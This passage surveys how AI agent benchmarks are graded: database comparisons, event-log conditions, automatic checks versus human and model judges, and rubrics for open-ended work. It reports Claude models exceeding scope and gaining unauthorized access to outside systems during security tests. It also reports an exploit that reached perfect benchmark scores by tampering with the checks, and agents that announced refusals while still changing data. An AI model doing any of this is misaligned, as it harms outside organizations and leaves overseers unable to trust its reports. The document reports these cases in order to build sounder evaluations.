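Most benchmarks give a score of 0 both to a run in which the agent destroyed data and to one in which it refused the task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) distinguishes these cases by comparing the database before and after the run. A failed run counts as safe if the agent made no unauthorized changes, and as damage if it did. One label marks runs in which the agent announced a refusal but changed the data anyway.

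Such a comparison depends on complete copies of the data. The test software in that study silently added a limit of 100 rows to any query that had none, which could have hidden damage beyond the hundredth row of a table, so the researchers set a much larger limit. *Agent-Diff* (2026) also copies the tables before and after each run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with an expected one to find duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects, and adds separate checks for requirements that can't be verified from the database.

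*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares users' rights and the database's settings as well as the data, and monitors certain protected records, called canaries. Its main measure is whether the agent lost or altered canaries without good reason and a recovery procedure failed to restore them. It separately counts the destructive commands the agent issued, whether or not they succeeded. Before the experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged each type of database to check that the comparison would detect the damage.

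They had also planned to measure whether protected rows leaked into the agent's output, but they never built this part. Comparing database states can't detect such leaks, because copying a row into a message doesn't change the row. One could put a unique string in the protected data and search the agent's messages for it, but this would miss information the agent revealed in other words.

### Why not require the right steps?

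A benchmark could record a correct sequence of actions and fail every agent that deviates from it. This would catch many forbidden steps, but it would also reject many good runs.

Another LifelongAgentBench task has five parts: add a shell to the system's list of permitted shells, make it a user's login shell, create a group, add the user to the group, and create a directory that belongs to the group. If the agent lists the shell before switching to it and creates the group before using it, the parts can still come in 20 different orders, and most parts can be done with more than one command. A recorded sequence would contain only one of these orders.

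On longer tasks, agents hardly ever follow the reference run. BizAgentBench has a reference run for every task, with an average of 112 tool calls. In 64 of its 65 successful runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made over 1.2 times as many calls as the reference, so exact matching would have failed at least those 64. Many of the extra calls only looked up information, sometimes repeatedly, which wastes time but breaks no rule.

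*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also generates a reference sequence for each command-line task, but for this reason it scores the final state and the observable side effects. An agent can pass with any sequence of actions that produces them.

Researchers can learn little from a failed run when only its final state is checked. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, call task success "a single bit" that doesn't show where a run went wrong. They took 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks and changed who held the necessary information and tools. In one version the agent had all the tools itself, while in another it had to work through six simulated colleagues without knowing what each could do. In every version, success depended on the final database and, for seven of the tasks, also on the content of the agent's messages.

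Hsu and Lu therefore compare every run with a reference sequence to measure how many of the necessary facts the agent obtained and how many of the necessary actions it completed. If the run failed, their program also labels the stage at which it stopped. The labels distinguish an agent that never requested a necessary fact from one that requested it but didn't get it, one that had every fact but didn't act, one that acted incorrectly, and one that took the right actions but still failed. Because the program labels only failed runs, an agent that succeeds by an unusual route still counts as successful.

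When agents had to work through the six simulated colleagues, failures from missing information fell from 37 to 10 across the four models tested, while failures at the acting stage hardly changed. The success rates alone couldn't have shown this. But the failure labels don't show why a fact was missing, since the agent may have asked badly or a colleague may have answered badly.

### Conditions on the event log

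A check can enforce rules about the process without prescribing every step. It needs an event log, a record of each action with its time and result, and conditions that any acceptable run must meet. Three kinds cover many business rules:

- **Always:** after every event, the account balance is at least $20.
- **Before:** for every payment, the log contains an earlier approval of the same amount to the same recipient.
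- **Never:** no event reads the salary file.

Suppose an agent has to look up an invoice, obtain approval and pay. The three ways of checking would judge these runs differently if the reference looks up the invoice first:

| Order of events | Final state | Recorded sequence | Conditions on the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up invoice, approval, payment | pass | pass | pass |
| Approval, look up invoice, payment | pass | fail | pass |
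| Look up invoice, payment, approval | pass | fail | fail |

Zhao and colleagues use conditions of this sort, which a program checks without a language model. They tested the conditions on valid runs that took a different route or order, which had to pass, and on runs that deliberately broke one rule, which had to fail. The reference run for each task also shows that an agent can meet all the conditions at once.

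For the three-files task, the check could require a `sleep` of at least one second to start and finish between the creation of one file and the next. The log has to record every program that the operating system starts, because if the agent puts all its commands in a script and runs it, a log of what the agent typed may show only the script's name. The log also has to record when each `sleep` finishes, because `sleep 1 &` runs the pause in the background while the next command starts immediately.

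The agent should also be unable to edit the log, since it could otherwise remove the record of a forbidden action. Even a complete log doesn't reveal an agent's reasons. If the agent in the lamp example looked up both customers' orders, the log wouldn't show which price it used. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which can't detect faulty reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour.

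### Effects outside the sandbox

A check inside a container can inspect only what is in the container. If an agent sends an email to a real person or changes something on a real website, the effect is on another computer. The check can't detect it, and destroying the container doesn't undo it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

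Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute that were deliberately connected to the internet. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

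In the institute's test, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. A check that only compared the retrieved data with the reference answer would return the same result whether or not the model had affected anyone outside that network.

Records of what the agents did are much more useful here, but somebody has to search them. Anthropic found three of the four security cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth case. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

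Preventing such effects is safer than looking for them afterwards. The sandbox can block all outside connections, and a program outside the container can record any attempt to make one. If a task requires email or messaging, the developers can provide a replica of the service. Agent-Diff does this for Slack, Box and a calendar. When an agent posts to the Slack replica, the message becomes a row in a database inside the test environment, where a check can inspect it.

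## Automatic checks compared with human judgement

Zheng and colleagues give "objective and reproducible evaluation" as the purpose of LifelongAgentBench's automatic checks. Without such checks, people would have to read each run and decide whether the agent did the task, or a language model would have to do it for them (a "model judge"). The argument for automatic checks has four premises:

- The same final state always gets the same verdict.
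- The verdict doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent writes.
- Another team can repeat the evaluation.
- Each verdict costs so little that researchers can score thousands of runs.

If all of these premises hold, a score depends on the agent and the tasks, not on who graded the runs or how tired they were. In practice, each premise holds for only some checks.

### Does the same state always get the same verdict?

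A check that reads only stored data always returns the same verdict on the same data. But many checks also depend on the clock, a live website or a program that is still loading. If *w* stands for all such influences, the check really computes:

*verdict = V(E_f, w)*

The verdict can then change even though *E_f* stays the same. The starting state can also vary, so two agents given the same instruction can face different tasks.

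XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes many such faults in OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to paste a screenshot at the cursor in a document. The set-up opens the document and presses the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line. If the word processor hasn't finished loading, the key presses have no effect, and an agent that puts the picture where the cursor is could fail. Other tasks depended on bookings for future dates, which became unavailable as time passed, or on websites that began to block automated visitors.

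Researchers can look for unstable verdicts by running a check several times on the same result. Zhang and colleagues use this as one of their tests of official checks, and require the same verdict from three runs. This catches checks whose verdicts vary a lot, but a check that gives the wrong verdict at random 5% of the time would still give the same verdict in all three runs in about 86% of cases.

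### Persuasion and tampering

A check that compares database tables does not use the agent's final message, so a confident claim of success does not affect the result. Wording can affect a check that looks for required words in the agent's answer, because an agent that mentions several possible answers is more likely to include the right one. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for websites and other software, reports that 176 WebArena tasks use this kind of check, while 45 require an exact match.

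An agent can also tamper with a check. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on Terminal-Bench and on two versions of SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, without solving any tasks. The official checks ran their tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify, and treated the output as valid. Most people who read those runs would have noticed that the agent hadn't fixed anything. A check should therefore run where the agent can't change it.

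### Can another team repeat the evaluation?

Zheng and colleagues use containers and fixed random seeds so that other researchers can reproduce their experiments. This works well for the check, which anyone can rerun on a saved final state. Repeating the agent's run is harder, because a company can change or withdraw the model the agent uses.

Other teams also need access to the check. Liu and colleagues published the answers and checking scripts for AgentBench's small development set, which has 26 operating-system tasks, but kept those for the 144 test tasks private. Withholding them makes it harder to train a model on the answers but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

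A different problem with public checks is that people change them. XLANG Lab reports that research groups ended up with their own versions of OSWorld, and that some modified tasks to get higher scores. WebArena has also diverged, but through corrections. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 faulty labels by hand, while *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and replaced many of the checks. Two teams can therefore report WebArena scores based on different checks.

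### The labour of writing checks

Let *W* be the time it takes people to write a task and its check, *n* the number of runs that the check scores, and *c* the cost of running it once. The cost of a verdict is then:

*cost per verdict = W / n + c*

*c* is close to zero for a script that runs in seconds. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents, recommends such checks for reinforcement learning because they are cheap, don't depend on another company's model, and always return the same result for the same input.

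People wrote about half of AgentBench's operating-system instructions. Liu and colleagues collected 6,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, and had eight annotators with a programming background select difficult ones. For each, the annotators wrote one or more instructions, a description, the set-up scripts and the check scripts, which took about two hours. They then verified the results. The finished test set has 144 tasks, including those that GPT-4 generated.

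Liu and colleagues tested 27 models, so two hours of work on a check comes to about four and a half minutes per run. If a person needed ten minutes to read and grade a run, the check would take as much time as grading 12 runs by hand, and training can use thousands of runs.

A benchmark still needs work after its release. XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before it released OSWorld in 2024. Users still found about 300 problems, and a team of around ten people then spent about two months fixing them. If they worked full time, that was roughly 3,200 hours, about eight times as long as the checks before release.

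The main objection to calling these checks objective is that people still exercise judgement when they write them. One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. An agent that selects both paragraphs together also changes the spacing of the empty line, while an agent that formats them separately does not. Both results are fine, but whoever wrote the original check had ruled one of them out, probably without realising it.

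In LifelongAgentBench, much of the early judgement came from a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the SQL queries and shell commands behind the tasks. Programs then tested them, and people reviewed a random 10%, or 50 of the 500 database tasks. Even if the reviewers had found no mistakes, this would be fairly weak evidence about the rest. If 28 of the 500 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

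Language models can also write the checks, but they tend to make them too strict. In all 36 combinations of models and tools that *VerifierBench* (2026) tested, the generated checks were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false fails it analysed came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. Running such a check on a correct solution would reveal the fault, but a model that writes a check for a new task often has no correct solution to use.

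### Judgement in public code

Defenders of automatic checks can reply that it is better to make a judgement once, in public code, than to make it again for every run. Anyone can read the code, find a mistake and correct it for all agents at once. A human grader's mistake, such as misjudging the empty line between two paragraphs, may never be noticed.

OSWorld's history supports this reply. Moonshot AI, OpenAI, ByteDance, Anthropic and others reported problems, and XLANG Lab published a log of its fixes. Most of the fixes changed the checks rather than the instructions, for instance by accepting several solutions where the original check accepted one. *WebArena Verified* replaced word searches with comparisons that account for the type of value, and checked the website's stored data when a task required a change. These changes reduced false fails by about 11% for the one agent for which the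 paper reports the effect.

The reply depends on people looking for mistakes and reporting them, but XLANG Lab found that most people who discovered a problem had no reason to tell anyone. Expert review can also miss errors in public code. Zhang and colleagues describe how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, after which 68.3% were discarded. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in the resulting benchmark still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

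Consistency also has a drawback, because a faulty check gives the same wrong verdict every time and repeating it doesn't help. By contrast, if three people grade a run independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The real benefit of a majority vote is smaller, since human errors are rarely fully independent.

Calling an automatic check "objective" is accurate if it means that the verdict doesn't depend on who runs the check or what they think of the agent. The check can still reflect opinion, and it can be wrong. A machine that marks multiple-choice exams is objective in the same way, although a teacher chose the questions and may have put a wrong answer in the key.

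### What re-audits of failed runs found

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed every run that the automatic check had failed in four experiments with GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks. They overturned a verdict only if evidence beyond the agent's own claim of success showed that it had met the request. The check had passed 192 runs, and the reviewers found 47 more successes among those it had failed. If all 192 passes were correct, the check passed 80% of the successful runs (its recall).

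These false fails distorted a comparison between two of the experiments. According to the check, an agent with a memory aid completed 49 tasks when it could take 15 steps but only 43 when it could take 25. After the review, the numbers were 58 and 57. Some false fails happened because agents reached a valid result but then ended the run in a way the check didn't accept. Agents with more steps may have had more opportunities to do this.

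Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. Two language models judged all 150 runs, and two groups of people then independently judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed.

| Benchmark | What the check inspects | Failed runs | False fails | Broken tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
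| OSWorld | Files and application state | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Altogether, 15.3% of the fails were wrong or came from tasks that the agent couldn't have completed. For example, one OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena's checks, which are the most similar to AgentBench's database checks, had no detectable errors, but the sample was only 24 runs. If 10% of WorkArena's fails were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

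Both audits covered only failed runs, so they could find false fails but not false passes. Zhang and colleagues tested official checks for both errors by constructing results that should pass and results that should fail. For τ²-bench, they used an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. Across six benchmarks, they found official checks too lenient more often than too strict. Web agents' scores may therefore understate their performance by less than the audits of failed runs suggest.

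### How model judges compare

Studies of judges often report Cohen's kappa, because raw agreement can be misleading. If two judges each pass a random 10% of runs, they agree 82% of the time without looking at anything. Kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic checks and a model judge with human verdicts on tasks in desktop programs. The checks agreed with people more closely than the judge did, particularly when success depended on details that screenshots don't show. However, Wei and colleagues accept a task only if a program can inspect its outcome, which gives the checks an advantage.

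On live websites, there is often no stored state to inspect, so researchers rely on model judges. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared three of them with human verdicts on two sets of runs. The first number in each cell is for 140 runs that the researchers' own experts labelled, and the second is for 106 runs that outside annotators labelled. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that were right, calculated here from the published rates:

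| Judge | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Precision (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | 70%, 20% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | 80%, 30% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | 99%, 60% |

Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier is too strict, whereas the older judges were too lenient. The 106 runs are a fairer test of it than the other 140, which its designers used to improve it. Its precision is much lower on the 106 runs partly because far fewer of them succeeded, so even a few false passes make up a large share of all passes.

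Using a newer model also changes the judge's accuracy. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge passed only 10% of the failed runs in the first set, but it rejected 44% of the successful ones.

The human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. On the 106 runs, the annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57, and the Universal Verifier agreed with their combined verdict at 0.58. After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably overlooked real failures, though some may have deferred to a confident explanation.

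Rosset and colleagues also discuss AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels. No model judge tested on it had a precision above 70%, while the human annotators agreed on 89.3% of verdicts. But Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful and considered 8 to be failures under their own guidelines.

Model judges can also report violations that did not occur. *PROBE* (2026) used a model to judge whether agents had broken company policies in 207 cases. The model reported violations in 77% of the cases, while people found them in 20%. It raised 121 false alarms and missed only 4 violations. Its recall was about 90%, but its precision was only 24%, so most of the agents a company investigated on the basis of its reports would have done nothing wrong.

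### What people still do better

A human grader can notice and report that an instruction has two reasonable readings, but an automatic check applies only the reading its author chose, and a fail doesn't show that there was another. In OSWorld, for example, some tasks required a purple background without specifying whether light purple was acceptable, and others required the agent to fill "all blank cells" without specifying in which part of the spreadsheet.

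People can also accept a good solution that nobody expected. OSWorld marked changing the background of VS Code, a code editor, as impossible because the built-in settings don't allow it. Some agents did it by installing an extension. A person who saw the new background could give them credit, but under the automatic check, an agent passed only if it declared the task impossible.

Harm that nobody listed is the hardest kind to catch for a check that tests only chosen conditions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted six types of fault in agents' runs and tested whether a checker with eight rules could find them. The checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two.

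One of the missed fault types was the use of a wrong tool. A new rule that required a particular sequence of tools caught all 50 of these faults and flagged none of the clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by real agents that the original checker had passed, possibly because those agents had found other ways to do the task. A person who understands the task can usually tell whether a departure from the expected sequence is harmful.

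*AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, describes grading long runs by hand as exhausting and error-prone. In its small, informal trials, a model judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

Researchers can save effort by having people read the runs on which an automatic check and a model judge disagree. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts with the recorded ones on 814 runs from three benchmarks and found contradictions in 81, so people would need to read only a tenth of the runs. People should also read a random sample of the other runs, as Dong and colleagues did with 30 runs on which their two model judges agreed. Otherwise, they would miss the mistakes that the check and the model judge share.

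## Tasks with open-ended outcomes

An automatic check can settle whether an agent did a task if three conditions hold:

1. Someone can write down, before the agent starts, what makes an outcome acceptable.
2. A program can observe, inside the sandbox, everything this description refers to.
3. The check passes every outcome that fits the description.

The third condition doesn't follow from the other two, because many checks compare the outcome with a reference answer, which may be only one of several acceptable outcomes. The four tasks below run from a closed outcome to an open-ended one:

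| Task | What a check can confirm | Condition that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the users on a machine | The number | None |
| Tidy a customer database | No duplicate customers, no lost orders | 3 |
| Make a sales dashboard | The figures match the database | 2 |
| Write a market report | The file opens and its sources exist | 1 |

Linux has accounts for system programs as well as for people, so even the first task has a single correct number only if the instruction defines which accounts count as users.

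For the second task, suppose the database's owner wants every customer listed once, all phone numbers in one format, and no order lost. A program can check all of this from the tables. But the agent could keep either id when a customer has two records, and it could reasonably move old addresses into a new table. Comparing the result with a single final state would reject nearly all of these solutions. Testing the owner's three requirements would accept more of them, but the queries might still fail on a table layout their author didn't expect.

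A company could decide in advance that a manager must be able to find last week's total on its dashboard of sales charts within ten seconds. This requirement is clear, but an automatic check can't test it directly because the sandbox has no manager to use the dashboard.

The market report doesn't meet even the first condition. A client who could list all the right conclusions beforehand wouldn't need the report, and its most valuable point may be one nobody had thought of.

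### Three causes of open-endedness

An outcome can be open-ended because the request is ambiguous. "Tidy the database" might or might not include deleting customers who haven't ordered for years. The owner probably intends one of these, and an agent that does the other has made a mistake. Rewriting the instruction removes the ambiguity, as it does for ambiguous SQL questions, but the agent then no longer has to notice that a request is ambiguous and ask about it.

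In other cases the request is clear but many results are equally good, as when a customer will take any morning flight under $300. The instruction can then stay as it is, but the check has to accept any of those results.

The hardest cause to deal with is that quality can be a matter of degree or taste. One logo can be better than another, but there is no point at which a logo becomes good enough, and two sensible clients may prefer different ones. A more precise instruction helps little, so someone has to look at the result and judge it.

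### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers copies of their past work. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's result. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

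Three people compare the agent's result with the freelancer's and judge, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A project counts as automated if the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers first tried a list of criteria for each project, but found that a result could satisfy the list and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

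In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, together worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can therefore measure progress on open-ended work without an automatic check, but people have to do the grading. Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, so making three judgements for each of the 230 projects in the private test set takes about 131 hours per agent.

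Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every result was a failure, so chance agreement would be about 95%. When evaluators compared two agents' results and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but they chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on whether a result is acceptable to fall as agents' work becomes more complex. A score of 41.3% depends on many more close decisions than a score of 2.5% did, so agreement is worth measuring again.

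The index also leaves out work that people couldn't easily judge from the files. Tutoring is missing because it requires interacting with a client, and improving a website's search ranking is missing because the effect takes time to appear. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that an agent could do 41.3% of all remote work.

### When experts disagree

Some work is so hard to judge that experts often disagree about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied this with proposals for AI safety research. (It is unrelated to Keren and colleagues' *A Matter of TASTE*.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four experienced researchers judged each set. They first scored each proposal from 1 to 5 alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

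Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. Afterward, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences they felt strongly about. Some disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, and discussion can remove these. Others were about whether a technique would work, and these may remain after discussion.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The estimate takes each proposal's score from a researcher in the other discussion pair, so different people may have scored the two proposals. A more common measure requires one other researcher to have scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

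The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The gap between the model and the human figure is probably real, but the benchmark is too small to rank the models.

Both figures also come from the easier cases, since Baig and colleagues removed the pairs on which the researchers had no clear preference. The reference answers are only opinions about plans, because nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which were more useful. A model that judged research better than the experts would therefore lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

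### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software projects evaluate code both with tests, which run the code and check what it does, and through review by maintainers, the people responsible for a project, who read proposed changes and decide whether to merge them into the project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the two methods.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its runs, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests that the human developers had written. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes, and none was good enough to merge without further work.

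Four of the 15 changes had passed all the tests. None of these included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems. One didn't correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours for each whole task, so the agent's work could still have saved time. But four changes is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

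The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixes both problems. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the rate of passing the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9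 points.

The reasons for rejection matter as much as the number of rejections. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they were false passes by any standard. Others worked but had bad style or ignored the project's conventions. A user who only wants the bug fixed may not care, but the maintainers will have to work with that code for years.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. But the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass. The newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may well be different for current models.

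Two findings are reasons not to simply use maintainers' decisions as the reference in benchmarks. First, the 68% means that maintainers would reject almost a third of the changes that the projects had once accepted. Second, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 changes by coding agents that were supposed to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine of them brought no significant improvement or made the software slower, and nearly half of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that their tests never covered.

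A program that timed the code before and after the change could have found the nine failures, but timing doesn't show whether code is easy to read. The main reason to combine tests with maintainers' judgment is that each works better for different requirements.

### Checking only what is necessary

The simplest partial remedy is to check conditions that every acceptable outcome has to meet and leave the rest open. For a market report, a check could require that the file opens, that it covers all the competitors the client named, and that its sales figures match the supplied spreadsheet. If *N* stands for all these conditions together, then:

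*acceptable ⇒ N*

A report that breaks any of the conditions is unacceptable, but a report can meet them all and still be useless. Passing the check therefore doesn't confirm that the work is good.

The failures in the Remote Labor Index suggest how much this would miss. In about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found the following problems, with some results having more than one:

| Problem | Share of agents' results |
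| --- | --- |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

A program can detect a file that doesn't open, or a video that lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. A childlike drawing made of basic shapes, or a house that looks different from one picture to the next, would be much harder to detect. A program that caught all the corrupted and incomplete results would have rejected between 36% and 53% of the results, depending on how much the two groups overlap. It would have passed the rest, although people considered almost all the results unacceptable.

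Such a check is still useful before human review, because reviewers don't have to spend time on files that don't open. Using it as the only reward in training is much riskier, because an agent gains nothing from improving anything the conditions leave out.

### Weighted rubrics and model judges

A rubric is a list of criteria with a score for each. It gives partial credit, and it can include qualities that a program can't measure, such as clarity, if a person or a language model scores them.

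Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym*, combine a rubric with ordinary code checks. They generated 13,500 tasks for agents that work with a user's files, such as merging spreadsheets or writing a report from them. For each task, GPT-5 wrote a checking program and, where necessary, a rubric. The program tests *m* conditions and gives each a result *bᵢ* of 0 or 1. A model judge gives each rubric criterion a score *qⱼ* of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and each criterion has a weight *wⱼ*, normally the same for all:

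*code score = (b₁ + … + b_m) / m*

*rubric score = Σ wⱼqⱼ / Σ wⱼ*

*total = 0.7 × code score + 0.3 × rubric score*

Bai and colleagues give the code score more weight because files and calculated values are the most reliable evidence that an agent did the work. If a task needs no qualitative judgement, the code score is the total score.

An average lets strengths in one area make up for failures in another. Suppose the code tests ten figures in a market report:

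| Report | Code score | Rubric score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All figures right, badly written | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| Three figures wrong, very well written | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| All figures right, no useful analysis | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The weighted score ranks the report with three wrong figures first, although many clients would prefer the clumsy but correct one. *Davinci-Tool*'s rule of multiplying the conditions would prevent this, since one wrong figure would reduce the total to 0, but it would also remove all partial credit. A compromise is to require the essential conditions and use the weighted score only for reports that meet them. In each case, someone has to choose the weights or decide which conditions are essential, and a different choice can change which agent wins.

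Generated checks can also be wrong, so Bai and colleagues filter them. They run each checking program on the untouched starting files, as *Davinci-Tool* does, and discard it if it already gives a substantial score. GPT-5.4 then looks for task requirements that the program misses and for requirements it adds that aren't in the task, such as exact wording. Human reviewers rated the quality of the checks in 50 of the resulting tasks at 3.92 out of 5, which is decent, but an average rating doesn't show how often the checks are wrong.

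In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) used this mixed scoring to train models by reinforcement learning. The agents ran in OpenClaw and Claude Code, two harnesses (software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work). After each run, the verifier examined the final files and returned one reward for the whole run.

Training raised the average score of Qwen3-30A3B, the larger of the two models trained, on 200 ClawGym test tasks from 52.64 to 62.62 in OpenClaw and from 37.06 to 51.87 in Claude Code. Part of this gain could come from learning what this kind of check rewards. Scores also rose by 11.71 and 17.28 points on PinchBench, a separate benchmark with its own checks, which makes it more likely that the models really improved. However, PinchBench also combines code checks with a model judge, and no human graded the results.

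Song and colleagues instruct their judge, GPT-5.4, not to call tools, open files or inspect the workspace. It receives the task, the output files, the rubric and sometimes a transcript of the agent's work, all as text. This makes the judging cheap and simple, but the judge can't open a dashboard to see whether the labels overlap, or recalculate a spreadsheet to see whether the totals change correctly. The code checks have to catch such faults, and they cover only the cases GPT-5 included when it wrote them.

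### Evaluators that run their own tests

An evaluator with tools can decide what to test after it has seen the result. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such an evaluator to help an agent improve its work on a task when no reference answer is available. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, serves as both agent and evaluator. Its weights stay fixed, and only the written instructions and procedures for each role change.

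The method has three rounds, with two attempts at the task in each:

1. The agent attempts the task. After the first round, one attempt can use a proposed new version of its instructions.
2. The evaluator inspects the files and the state of the environment with tools. It records which requirements the attempt met, which it broke and which remain unresolved.
3. If there is a proposed new version of the evaluator's instructions, both versions examine the same attempts. A separate reviewer, whose own instructions never change, compares their reports in both orders, and the new version replaces the old one only if it wins both times.
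4. The evaluator's findings determine which attempt so far is best. The agent's new instructions stay only if the attempt that used them is the one chosen.
5. An editor, also a language model, turns the findings into proposals for the next round.

In one example, the evaluator first checked a budget workbook by reading only its labels and headers, which were all present. Under its updated procedure, it also read the expense and revenue cells and recalculated the totals to test whether the budget was correct.

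Lin and colleagues tested the method on 600 office tasks from AutomationBench, 97 customer-service tasks from τ³ Banking, and 133 tasks from GDPval, which asks for professional documents such as reports and spreadsheets. The first two columns give pass rates, and the third gives the average quality according to GDPval's rubrics:

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
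| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the original evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Full method without new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Full method with a fixed evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Full method | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

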